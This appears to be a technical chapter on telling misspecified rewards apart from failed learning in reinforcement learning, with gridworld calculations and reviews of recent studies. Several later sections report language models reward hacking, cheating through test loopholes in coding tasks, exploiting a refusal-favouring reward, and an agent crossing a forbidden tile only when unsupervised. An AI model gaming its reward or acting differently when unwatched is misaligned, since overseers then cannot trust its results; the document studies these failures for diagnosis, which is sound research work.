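The coefficient predicts the result of training better when it uses more judgements. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used it to discard unpromising machine-written rewards for a racing game before training. They later tested whether the reward with the higher coefficient produced the agent that their automatic judge preferred. The prediction was clearly better than chance only with about 100 judgements. Their runs had collected ten per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had probably helped little.

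A single score can also hide the most important error. Twelve episodes make 66 pairs, and a reward that gets only one pair wrong scores 0.97, even if the mistake is ranking an exploit above the intended behaviour. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related criticism of ranking accuracy, the usual test for learned reward models. Such measures count every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training in different ways.

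Jueng's grid shows why the pairs matter more than the score. Suppose the designer ranks the agent's possible outcomes, from best to worst, as reaching the goal, wandering forever, and falling into the pit.

| Pit reward | Return: goal | Return: wandering | Return: pit | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6.38 | −2.00 | −8.86 | 1.00 |
| +5 | 6.38 | −2.00 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| +20 | 6.38 | −2.00 | 16.86 | −0.33 |

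At +5, the score is low only because the pit ranks above wandering. The goal still ranks first. At +20, the pit also ranks above the goal.

A reward that ranks the intended behaviour highest may still give an agent too little to learn from. An agent can't exploit a reward given only for success by looping or ending the episode early, but if it never succeeds, it receives zero for everything it tries. This happened in Verma's run on a task that was too hard.

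## Finding which part of the learning failed

If the reward ranks the intended behaviour first but the agent still does something else, the fault is in the learning. An engineer can look for it by changing one part of the training at a time while keeping the written reward fixed. She should judge each change by how well the trained agent does on the original task, because some changes, such as starting the agent closer to the goal, also make high scores easier to get.

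| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that supports the suspicion | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Start episodes near the goal, or begin with demonstrations | The agent now succeeds from the usual start | It fails even when it starts beside the goal |
| Credit assignment | Raise the discount factor, or shorten the delay before the reward | The agent learns from successes it used to ignore | Nothing changes, although the log contains many successes |
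| Function approximation | Replace the network with a table, or train it on the correct values | The table succeeds where the network failed | The table fails too |
| Too little training | Extend the run | The return keeps rising | The return stays flat |
| Faulty code | Run the program on a tiny task with a known answer | It gets the wrong answer | It gets the right answer |

Exploration is worth checking first, because a failure there can hide other causes. An agent that has never reached the goal has no success to learn from, so better credit assignment will make no difference, even if credit assignment is also at fault.

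### Exploration

The quickest check is to count how often the agent has reached the goal. Jueng's teaching tool logs every step, and students use the log to map how often the agent visited each cell. If the agent has reached the goal only a few times, it has had little chance to learn the goal's value. If it has reached the goal hundreds of times and still goes elsewhere, the problem is in what it learns from those visits.

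A stronger test is to start some episodes next to the goal and gradually move the start back to its usual place. If the agent can see its whole state, this doesn't change which action is best in any cell. If the agent then succeeds from the usual start, it probably failed before because it never found the goal. If the agent can't learn even the last step to the goal, more exploration won't help.

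The engineer can also train the agent to copy the reference behaviour and then continue with ordinary training. If the agent keeps the behaviour, the original training had only failed to find it. If the agent drifts away from the behaviour and its return falls, the learning algorithm has some other fault. If it drifts away and its return rises, the reward was wrong after all.

A third option is to give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but a poor result with a bonus is hard to interpret. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested one such bonus on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On a five-by-five grid, ordinary training succeeded in 99.8% of episodes. The agent succeeded every time with a bonus weight of 0.01, but in only 15% of episodes with a weight of 0.1. On an eight-by-eight grid, ordinary training succeeded in only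 2.3% of episodes, and every bonus weight tested gave a success rate below 1%.

On the larger grid, the same training algorithm reached 100% with a hand-written reward that included bonuses for progress, so the agent could learn the task with more guidance. Such bonuses both help the agent find the goal and shorten the delay before a reward, so this result alone doesn't show whether exploration or credit assignment was the problem. The number of successes logged during ordinary training would help to decide.

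### Island Navigation

In the Island Navigation task, Çağatan and Zhao's smaller language models learned to walk into the water. The goal is four steps from the start, and the nearest water is three steps away. Whether the reward is sound depends partly on the penalty for entering the water, which differs between published versions of the task.

In the code that Leike and colleagues released, every step costs 1 point, the goal is worth 50, and entering the water ends the episode. The code also subtracts 50 points for entering the water, but only from the true reward, which the agent doesn't see. MASA's *Island Navigation*, a later version of the task, takes the 50 points off the written reward instead. With the 50-step limit that Çağatan and Zhao used, the returns are:

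| Behaviour | Written reward, original code | True reward, original code | Written reward, MASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Walk straight into the water | −3 | −53 | −52 |
| Wander until time runs out | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Çağatan and Zhao almost certainly trained their models without the water penalty, judging by the scores. Before training, the four sizes of model averaged between −2.1 and −7.6. With the penalty, drowning and wandering would both score around −50, so the models would have had to reach the goal in almost half of their episodes to average this much. Each seed's average covered ten episodes, so one more arrival at the goal would have raised it by almost 10 points. But for three of the four sizes, the standard deviation between seeds was below 0.4, which would require every seed of a given size to have reached the goal the same number of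 times.

(The largest model's average of −2.1 is slightly too high for a three-step walk into the water. The study's program may differ from the released code in some small way.)

The written reward therefore ranks drowning above wandering, while the true reward ranks it slightly below. But reaching the goal earns 49 points more than drowning, so the reward is sound at the optimum. GPT-5-mini, a larger model with no training on the task, scored exactly 46 in four of five seeds. Both of the older algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested also learned to reach the goal, though they entered the water more than 100 times on the way. (These results leave out the worst quarter of the runs.)

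Çağatan and Zhao's explanation is that drowning quickly scores better than wandering when no attempt succeeds. Their training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt in a group of four with this formula:

A = (R − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Here R is the attempt's return. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula gives these scores for groups in which at least three attempts drown after three steps:

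| Returns of the four attempts | Score for each −3 | Score for the fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, −3, −50 (the fourth wanders) | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| −3, −3, −3, −5 (the fourth drowns later) | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| −3, −3, −3, −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −3, −3, −3, 46 (the fourth reaches the goal) | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The top row supports their explanation. The second row shows that drowning two steps late lowers an attempt's score as much as wandering for the whole episode, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. But if even one attempt reaches the goal, the signs reverse and training discourages drowning. So comparing attempts causes trouble only while none of them succeeds.

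Before training, the smallest model already averaged −3.2, about the return for walking straight into the water. A model that always moved left, or always moved right, would get almost exactly this score. The habit of walking into the water therefore probably came before training. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the models mistake the water for the goal because entering either one ends the episode, but this can't explain the behaviour of a model with no experience of the task.

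Training could do little to correct this habit. When all four attempts drown after three steps, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The two middle-sized models started at −7.6 and −5.8, so they could gain a few points by drowning sooner. This fits Çağatan and Zhao's report that the return improved slightly and then stopped at a poor level.

A model that only sometimes finds its way also has a reason to give up. Suppose it sets out for the goal, reaches it in four steps with probability q, and otherwise wanders until time runs out. This beats drowning on average when

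46q − 50(1 − q) > −3

which requires q to be above 49%. With a limit of ten steps, a failed attempt would cost only 10 points, and the model would need to succeed just 12.5% of the time. Shortening the episodes would therefore be a reasonable test. The goal is only four steps away, so the best policy would stay the same.

The goal is easy to find by chance. On the released map, an agent that picks every move at random reaches the goal before the water about 22% of the time if there is no time limit, so about 63% of groups of four attempts would contain at least one success. Rainbow, one of the two older algorithms, began training with entirely random moves and gradually reduced them, so it would have had plenty of successes to learn from. The small language models failed at this easy search because they kept making much the same moves.

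### Why the remedies failed

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies and concluded that the failures in their gridworlds resist the standard ones. The evidence for the drowning problem is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

Two of the remedies changed the prompt. One added instructions to value unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. The other included the model's last ten steps instead of its last two. Çağatan and Zhao show results for both on Absent Supervisor, where the exploration prompt made the model try more at first, but it still settled on the forbidden shortcut. The written reward in that task favours the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent, so more exploration should not have stopped the model from taking it. The results don't show whether either change would help a model that walks into the water.

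Çağatan and Zhao did test finer credit assignment on Island Navigation. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same score, while a variant called GiGPO also compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. The models drowned just as before. This is expected if no attempt reached the goal, because there would be no success to assign credit for, and Çağatan and Zhao give the same reason. The result does not show that credit assignment would work well once the model began to succeed.

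The last remedy was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being less predictable. At a weight of 0.01, the bonus had no effect on the drowning. At 0.1, the model wrote incoherent text and its reward swung between large negative values.

The weakness of this bonus is that it applies to each token. The models write out their reasoning before choosing a move, so they can vary the wording a lot and still walk in the same direction. Çağatan and Zhao similarly argue that the models needed to commit to a different route for several steps, and that small variations in wording don't produce that.

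A more direct test would change the moves themselves, for instance by replacing the first few with random ones. Another would start whole groups of attempts beside the goal. An agent that starts directly above the goal and moves at random reaches it before the water about 51% of the time, so about 94% of groups of four attempts would contain a success. If the models still learned to drown, poor exploration would no longer be a convincing explanation.

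One of the three runs with the largest model learned to reach the goal without such help. All three used the same reward and settings, so the other two failed because of the actions they happened to try.

### Credit assignment

Once the log contains successes, the engineer can ask whether the agent learns from them. One test is to raise the discount factor.

Jueng trained agents on the standard grid with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.95. After 600 episodes, the agents with 0.5 and 0.95 earned the best possible undiscounted return, 9.3, while those with 0 averaged −6.1.

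With a discount factor of 0, each estimate covers only the next reward. Every move from the start gives a reward of -0.1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another, and the goal affects its choices only in the cells next to the goal. The agent is already getting the highest discounted return possible, so this counts as failed learning only if the discount factor is a setting of the algorithm and not part of the task.

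The agent succeeded with a discount factor of 0.5 even though this corresponds to an effective horizon of only two steps and the goal is eight steps away. In this grid, going to the goal beats wandering forever at any discount factor above 0, but the advantage shrinks from 8.38 points at 0.95 to 0.08 points at 0.5 and about one millionth of a point at 0.1. A difference of 0.08 can be enough when the agent stores exact values in a table and the task has no chance events. The errors in a neural network's estimates might hide that difference, so a discount factor that works in a small test can still be too low for the full task.

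The engineer can also leave the discount alone and change the update rule so that the reward affects the estimates for earlier actions sooner. With the one-step rule, the agent has to repeat an eight-step route eight times before the estimate for the first move begins to reflect the goal's reward. If the program instead moves each estimate toward the return that actually followed, the first success changes all eight estimates. At a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate for the first move rises from zero to 0.3 × 6.38, or about 1.91. If the agent now learns from the same number of successes as before, slow credit assignment was the problem.

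Such a change can also reveal a wrong assumption in the update rule. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, the agent can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 points on its way to a goal worth 50. After drinking it, the agent takes random actions 90% of the time, so it takes far longer to reach the goal and loses a point for every extra step. Walking around the flask earns more reward on average, but Rainbow learned to drink the whisky.

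Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, whose update rule uses the value of the best next action, max Q(s′,a′). This assumes that the agent will be able to take that action, which is seldom true after the whisky. Leike and colleagues then replaced the rule with one called Sarsa:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, so the estimates include the effect of the random moves. With this rule, the agent learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues note that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid it when each update covers three steps instead of one. The reward was the same in all these versions, so the fault was in the original update.

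### Function approximation

An engineer can test whether a neural network is the problem by shrinking the task until every state fits in a table. If an agent using the table learns the intended behaviour and one using the network doesn't, even when both train on the same recorded experience, the network is the likely cause.

To find out what is wrong with the network, the engineer can train it directly on the correct value of every state in the small task, which value iteration can compute. If the network can't reproduce these values, it may be too small, or its input may lack necessary information. If it can reproduce them but fails when it learns from its own estimates, the problem is probably the instability that comes from updating one estimate with another.

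Fu and colleagues used exact answers in this way to study Q-learning. They found that large networks made learning more stable, so trying a larger network is a sensible early test.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn during long training, a problem called loss of plasticity. To test for this, the engineer can train a new network of the same size on the stored experience, using the same learning targets. If the new network fits the targets well and the old one can't, the problem is in the old network, and resetting part or all of it would be a better response than changing the reward.

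Sometimes the algorithm can't represent the right policy, however large the network is. Leike and colleagues describe a room with two boxes, where an opponent puts the reward in the box that the agent seems less likely to choose, so the best policy is to choose at random. Rainbow learns a single preferred action for each state, but it still chose at random by walking into a wall until a random exploratory move took it left or right.

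Rainbow relied on random moves to leave the wall, which worked while those moves were common. By the end of training, only 1% of its moves were random. If it picked evenly from four directions, half of those would go left or right, giving it about a 39% chance of leaving the wall within the 100-step limit. Training Rainbow for longer would not have helped, since its policy got worse as random moves became rarer. The other algorithm, A2C, learns a probability for each action and solved the room almost perfectly.

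When the agent is a language model, it may fail because it misreads its input. Distributional Shift is a gridworld in which the agent must walk around lava to reach a goal. In one failed episode described by Çağatan and Zhao, GPT-5-mini concluded that it was directly below a gap when it was still below a lava tile. It moved up and ended with a return of −55, compared with 40 in a successful episode.

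An engineer could test this explanation by giving the model its row and column as numbers. If it then avoided the lava, the mistake was in how it read the map. Smaller models learned the task well from the map, so it contains enough information.

### Too little training

The obvious test for undertraining is to run the same training for longer. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper earned an average return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600 episodes with the same reward. The agent could therefore learn much better behaviour from this reward than it had by episode 1,000, and nothing suggests that 882 is the limit.

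The number of episodes understates the extra training. A Hopper episode normally ends when the robot falls over, so episodes become longer as the robot improves. The last 600 episodes probably contained far more than 60% as many steps as the first 1,000. For tasks like this, steps are a better basis for comparing runs.

Changing the reward helped much less on Hopper. In another experiment, a language model wrote a reward and revised it after short trial runs, which could use up to 600 episodes in total. A new agent then trained for 1,000 episodes with the final version and earned 525. Training for longer with the same total number of episodes worked better.

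Part of the trouble was the paper's automatic check for high reward with little success, which wrongly flagged the reward as faulty. Hopper has no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and the check raised a warning in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The paper later replaced this check with one based on whether the return was rising or falling. This stopped the false warnings, but the return on Hopper was still only 472.

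Longer training made little difference on the harder grid tasks. Increasing training from 3,000 to 4,500 episodes raised the success rate from 2.3% to 4.7% on the eight-by-eight DoorKey grid, and from 11.7% to 12.9% on KeyCorridor, another task with a key and a locked door. Undertraining is a poor explanation when 50% more episodes help so little. However, a flat return is weaker evidence against undertraining than a rising return is for it, because an agent that seldom reaches the goal can improve suddenly once it has succeeded a few times.

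Short trial runs can also mislead. The paper included a check for agents that had stopped improving, but the check needed more than 1,000 episodes and the usual trial lasted 500. In those trials it could never raise a warning, so it couldn't help distinguish a slow learner from a stuck one.

A slow learner may need a different setting rather than more episodes. In Jueng's grid, agents with learning rates of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 all reached the best return within 600 episodes, but those with 0.05 took visibly longer. An engineer who stopped the runs early might have concluded that only some of the agents could learn the task.

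### Errors in the learning code

Earlier checks covered the code that calculates the reward, but the code that learns from it can be wrong too. Tiny tasks with known answers can reveal many such errors in minutes, so it makes sense to run them before the slower tests above. The following answers assume a discount factor of 0.95:

| Tiny task | Correct answer | Likely fault if the answer is wrong |
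|---|---|---|
| One step, with a reward of 1 | The state's value is 1 | The reward doesn't reach the value estimate |
| Two steps, with a reward of 1 on the second | The first state's value is 0.95 | The discount or the link between states is wrong |
| One step, where one action earns 1 and the other 0 | The agent picks the first action | The policy update has the wrong sign |
| One step, where a signal shows which action earns 1 | The agent follows the signal | The observation doesn't reach the policy |
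| A reward of 1 per step with no natural end, cut off after ten steps | The state's value is 20 | The program treats the cut-off as a real ending |

The last task tests whether the program mistakes a time limit for a real ending, which is a common error. When the limit exists only to keep training runs short, the agent should still count the rewards it would have earned afterwards. Otherwise, the value settles at about 6.9 instead of 20. When the limit is part of the task, the ending is real, and the agent may need to see how much time is left.

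The opposite mistake is to keep adding future reward after the episode has really ended. In Jueng's grid, a state that ends the episode should add only its own reward to the update. If the program also adds the value of the next episode's starting cell, it values each trip to the goal as if it led to another trip, and the starting cell's value comes out as 18.96 instead of 6.38.

Such an error can look exactly like a bad reward. With the pit worth +5, the goal should be the better choice. But if the update treats the end of an episode as a return to the start, the shorter trip to the pit can repeat more often, and the value of that trip becomes 21.57. An agent that learned perfectly from this update would walk into the pit, and an engineer who looked only at its behaviour might blame the reward or exploration.

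The program also has to learn from the action that actually took place. In a gridworld about switching agents off, Leike and colleagues let the environment override the agent's chosen move during an interruption. They had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the move the environment carried out, because otherwise the agent would have linked the result to a move it never made.

Passing the tiny tests doesn't prove that the program is correct, because some errors appear only in longer tasks. Jueng's standard grid is a useful next step, since value iteration gives the correct value for every cell. Over ten long runs, the largest error in any cell's value averaged 0.34. A start value of 18.96 would be off by far more than that.

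## Reading training curves, random seeds and the effect of more optimization

The tests so far take extra work, such as writing a reference behaviour or building a tiny task. Most engineers already have training curves, and many have several runs with different seeds or network sizes. These can help engineers decide where to look first, but they are easy to misread.

### Two curves

The most useful plot shows the written reward and a separate measure of success during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. If the reward climbs while success stays low, the reward probably favours something other than success. If both stay low, either the reward gives the agent too little to learn from or the learning has failed for some other reason.

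The first curve has to show the reward the agent received, not the value its network predicts. The textbook mentions a policy learned from recorded data that picks actions the data doesn't support, because the network overestimates their value. For that policy, a plot of predicted value against success would make the reward look wrong, although the error is in the learning.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sorted robot failures by this pattern. The robots started with random actions, and their only reward came from a model that used video of the robot to estimate its progress toward a goal. The researchers compared their own model, also called SOLE-R1, with GPT-5, Gemini and others on 40 tasks. For each task, they plotted the model's highest progress estimate against the highest true reward the robot achieved. They called a failure "reward hacking" if the estimate was high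 and the true reward low, and "signal-limited" if both were low.

With GPT-5 and Gemini, most failures were reward hacking. These models might take a gripper close to an object for a successful grasp, and the robots learned to produce such scenes. With SOLE-R1, most failures were signal-limited, often because the model missed a brief event such as a latch releasing. In a review of 100 attempts by hand, imagined success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's. Missed contacts or changes of state accounted for 14% and 34%. (The percentages are too fine for 100 attempts divided among four models, so the review may have covered 100 for each.)

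The reward may have been wrong in the second group as well as the first. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 without genuine examples of failed attempts, reward hacking became more common. When they removed its written reasoning, signal-limited failures became more common. The robots' learning algorithm was the same throughout, so changes to the reward model alone moved failures from one pattern to the other.

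A signal-limited failure can therefore come from either failed learning or a wrong reward. If SOLE-R1 would give a successful attempt a high score, the robot failed to find behaviour that earns a high reward. If SOLE-R1 would score a successful attempt no higher than a failed one, the reward is misspecified. Scoring a few videos of successful attempts with SOLE-R1 would show which cause applies.

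The plot also shows the highest progress at any moment, while the robot maximizes the sum of rewards over time. A robot that holds a moderate score for a long time may earn a high return without appearing on the plot as reward hacking.

### How often each pattern occurs

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted both patterns among rewards for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. The rewards came from Eureka and URDP, two systems in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them based on how the trained agents perform.

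| System | Learning collapse: reward and success both near zero | Gaming: high reward, failed task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

Collapse was two to three times as common as gaming, but these figures are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues give no numerical cut-offs for "near zero" or "high" in their class descriptions, and machine-written rewards can have very different scales. They also don't say how many reward functions or seeds the percentages are based on. The table covers the rewards the systems generated, probably including drafts they later discarded, so it may overstate how often a finished reward fails.

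Yang and colleagues blame the reward for both patterns. In one of their examples, an agent had to lift a pot with two hands, and a term for the pot's speed made the reward so noisy that the agent learned nothing. In another, an agent had to open a pair of scissors and collected reward by holding them slightly open. Either diagnosis could be wrong by the definitions used here. Lifting the pot may still have earned the most reward despite the noise, in which case the first agent's collapse was an optimization failure. The second agent's behavior was also an optimization failure if opening the scissors wide would have earned more than holding them slightly open.

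Another experiment in the paper shows how to check the reward itself. For each of three tasks, people steered a real robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts, and the researchers scored every attempt with the machine-written rewards. They then compared scores in pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. Rewards that a language model wrote in one go, without feedback, scored the success higher in an average of 53.9% of pairs, barely better than guessing. For lifting a pot, the figure was 47.9%. Rewards written with the help of the paper's method averaged 96.5%.

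No agent trains in this test, so poor learning can't affect the result. If the researchers had applied it to the collapsed rewards, they could have counted how many favoured success at all. (They compared average reward per time step, which would hide any advantage from making an episode longer.)

### False alarms

The reward-hacking alarm in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* checks for the two-curve pattern automatically, going off when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. As on Hopper, it went off in every round on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and led the language model to remove useful terms from the reward. The alarm went off because the success rate was always zero and returns in the hundreds or thousands easily exceeded 0.5. HalfCheetah's average return was 2,040 with the faulty alarm, 2,190 when the language model wrote a reward and never revised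 it, and 2,215 after the researchers replaced the alarm. The standard deviations were between about 400 and 700, so it isn't clear how much harm the false alarms did on this task.

An alarm of this kind can misfire even when success is clearly defined. Suppose an agent gets 0.3 points for picking up a key and 0.3 for unlocking a door. If it does both in every episode but hasn't yet found the goal, its average reward is 0.6 and its success rate is zero. The alarm would fire even though the reward is guiding the agent in the right direction.

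The paper suggests that such false alarms may occur on the grid task KeyCorridor, where turning off the alarm raised success from 71% to 100% in a test with three seeds. This is weak evidence, because success with the normal settings ranged from 35% to 87% across the paper's separate experiments on that task. With the alarm's reward threshold at 1.0 instead of 0.5, success was slightly higher on the DoorKey-8×8 grid and slightly lower on KeyCorridor.

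Sometimes the pattern does identify a bad reward. On DoorKey-8×8, one machine-written reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time.

A rough calculation supports the diagnosis. Suppose reaching the goal takes 20 steps, adds 1 point and ends the episode. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is at most about 1.19, including the 0.02 points for each step forward. An agent that circles for a long time, with three steps forward for every turn, collects about 0.75 × 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 1.5. Circling is then the better policy under this reward, so more training would not stop it.

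The replacement alarm for these robots compares the two halves of a trial run and warns if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. A falling return is better evidence of a learning problem than of a wrong reward, since training pushes the agent to increase its return even when the reward is badly chosen.

The paper also tested whether the specific warnings were useful by giving the language model only the numbers and a general list of common mistakes. Average success was 10 points lower on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 points lower on KeyCorridor, but the 95% confidence intervals for both differences included zero, so most of the benefit may have come from the general list.

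### Crossing rewards with seeds

When some runs succeed and others fail, an engineer can ask how much of the difference comes from the reward and how much from the seed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examined this by training agents with every combination of five machine-written rewards and five seeds, for a total of 25 runs per task.

The calculation starts with the average result for each reward over the five seeds. Some variation between these averages would occur by chance, so the method subtracts it:

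variance due to the reward = (M_reward − M_residual) / 5

M_reward is five times the variance of the reward averages. M_residual measures the variation left after accounting for each reward's average and each seed's average. For example, if the reward averages have a variance of 0.20, M_reward is 1.00. If M_residual is 0.05, the variance due to the reward is (1.00 − 0.05)/5 = 0.19. If the seed contributes nothing, the reward's share of the total variance is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.05), or 79%.

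The shares on the four tasks were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets. (Reacher is a simulated arm that has to touch a target.)

| Task | Due to the reward | Due to the seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–85) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

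Only the DoorKey-8×8 result is reasonably clear. On that task, trying another reward is far more likely to change the outcome than trying another seed. Hopper's 7% fits the earlier finding that longer training helped that robot more than a new reward, but the interval is so wide that the reward could account for most of the variation. The remainder may include variation from rewards that work only with certain seeds, but the calculation can't separate that from chance with one run per combination.

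A reward can account for a large share of the variation in behaviour without being misspecified. In Jueng's grid, the agent reaches the goal when the pit is worth −10 and ends in the pit when it is worth +5, whatever the seed. A crossed design with these two rewards would attribute all the variation to the reward. But reaching the goal still gives a higher return when the pit is worth +5, so the failure is in the learning. A small share doesn't show that the reward is correct either, because five rewards with the same flaw could all produce the same bad behaviour.

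### How much repeated runs can show

Repeating a run with new seeds shows how reliably the misbehaviour occurs but doesn't identify its cause. A few clean runs are weak evidence that the reward is safe. If one run in five ends in an exploit, five runs in a row will all be clean about a third of the time.

Exploits can also appear at different times in different runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems and could cheat through a known loophole. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. The onset varied substantially even between runs with the same settings.

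For each of eight sets of settings, five of ten runs were used to predict the median onset in the other five. The prediction was off by an average of 23.5%, partly because five runs are a small sample to check it against. If training stops near the typical onset, some runs will therefore show no obvious misbehavior while others misbehave badly under the same reward.

A model's behaviour before training didn't reliably predict the onset either, as some models that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach it. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from ten runs of a smaller model, and it predicted the median onset for the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. The simulator can help with choosing settings because it predicts when an agent will exploit a loophole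 in this kind of training, but it doesn't show whether an unfamiliar reward has one.

### More optimization as a test

Another common test is to train the agent for longer or give it a larger network. A better-optimized agent should behave more like the optimal policy, so its behaviour should reveal what the reward favours. The likely cause is therefore the reward if the misbehaviour grows, and failed learning if it fades.

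The test works only if the agent really does earn more written reward. Even then, the result depends on what the agent did before.

| Change in behaviour as the written return rises | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From intended to unwanted | The reward is misspecified | Larger networks stop the merging cars |
| From unwanted to intended | The learning had failed | A language model stops walking into the water and reaches the goal |
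| From one unwanted behaviour to another | Unclear | With the pit at +5, the agent stops wandering and walks into the pit |
| From always unwanted to sometimes unwanted | Probably both faults | In Absent Supervisor, the agent stops crossing the forbidden tile when watched but continues when unwatched |

In the first two rows, the agent's own training produced the reference behaviour, so the test amounts to comparing returns. In the merging-cars example, a smaller network had already found the intended policy and earned less with it, which shows that the reward favours the unwanted policy. In the second row, the reward may still have an exploit that the agent hasn't found.

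The third row is the easiest to misread. Early in training at +5, the agent walks into the pit more often and its return rises, just as would happen with a wrong reward, although reaching the goal is worth more than either behaviour. The language models that learned to drown faster on the island are a similar case.

In the fourth row, the misbehaviour declines but levels off at about half of the episodes, the ones without a supervisor. The decline alone would suggest that the reward is not at fault, so an engineer needs to check whether the misbehaviour disappears or levels off.

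### Pan and colleagues' experiments

Pan and colleagues were the first to study systematically how an agent's capability affects its response to a flawed reward. They trained agents of different sizes on each of their nine flawed rewards. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Flawed rewards | Rewards for which true reward fell | Rewards for which it fell suddenly |
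|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sudden falls, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, make small experiments unreliable. An engineer who tested only networks too small to learn to stop the merging cars would have seen nothing in the trend to suggest that a fall was coming.

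Early agreement between the written and true rewards did not prevent bad behaviour later. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two across 30 episodes from the same policy, both early in training and later. In most cases it was positive, even for written rewards that eventually led to bad behaviour.

People could disagree about whether some of the "bad" behaviour is bad. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it included the political cost of acting before the public saw a crisis. In the blood glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which lowered their true reward because it measured the cost of treatment. Many people would prefer the larger networks' policies in both cases. The claim that misbehaviour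 grows with capability therefore depends on the chosen true reward being a good measure of what people want.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, and the results show why varying network size alone isn't enough. In Riverraid, larger networks revealed no problem, but longer training did. When the reward gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

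The other two were the precision of the actions in the traffic task and the amount of testing for infections in the COVID task. Increasing either one lowered the true reward but left the written reward roughly the same. These changes fit the test less well, because the agents weren't clearly better at maximizing the reward. More precise actions and better observations also change which policies are available, so the optimal policy may change. If the written return stays level while the behaviour gets worse, the reward may score both behaviours equally, as it does in Boat Race.

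Because the transitions gave little warning, Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, though some reached almost 90% on others. Even a good detector of this kind would show only that a policy differs from the accepted one, not whether the reward favours it.

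### Newer evidence on scale

In several recent studies of language models, misbehaviour under a flawed reward did not simply grow with model size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model then judged the results.

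| Model size (parameters) | Responses judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

With the smallest model, the written reward rose during training while the quality of the responses fell. The reward is misspecified, because the model gave better responses before training but earned less reward. The misbehaviour fades with model size, which under the simple test would point to failed learning, but even for the largest model, the judge rated 54.9% of responses worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning. When the reward also checked the answer, hacking in the largest model fell to 11.9% and the share of worse responses fell to 26.4%.

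Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms using an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for anything else. The optimal policy is to repeat that sentence. Hacking rates were 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate was 67.2% for the smallest model and 45.5% for one with 8 billion parameters.

The paper recommends GRPO when the reward is doubtful, but GRPO was also the slowest of the three algorithms to reach a high reward with the smallest model. Its apparent resistance may therefore be partly a failure to optimize, and longer training could remove that advantage.

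Models of similar size can also respond very differently to the same reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) first trained models on examples that included cheating, then used reinforcement learning with a reward the models could exploit. Cheating peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B but stayed near zero in Llama3.1-8B. An engineer who tested only the Llama model would have had no reason to suspect the reward.

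*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in a programming environment, similar to the transitions that Pan and colleagues saw. Models cheated visibly only if they also showed a measurable ability to reason about how the automatic tests would judge their code. One reason size sometimes matters may be that a model needs to understand the scoring before it can exploit it.

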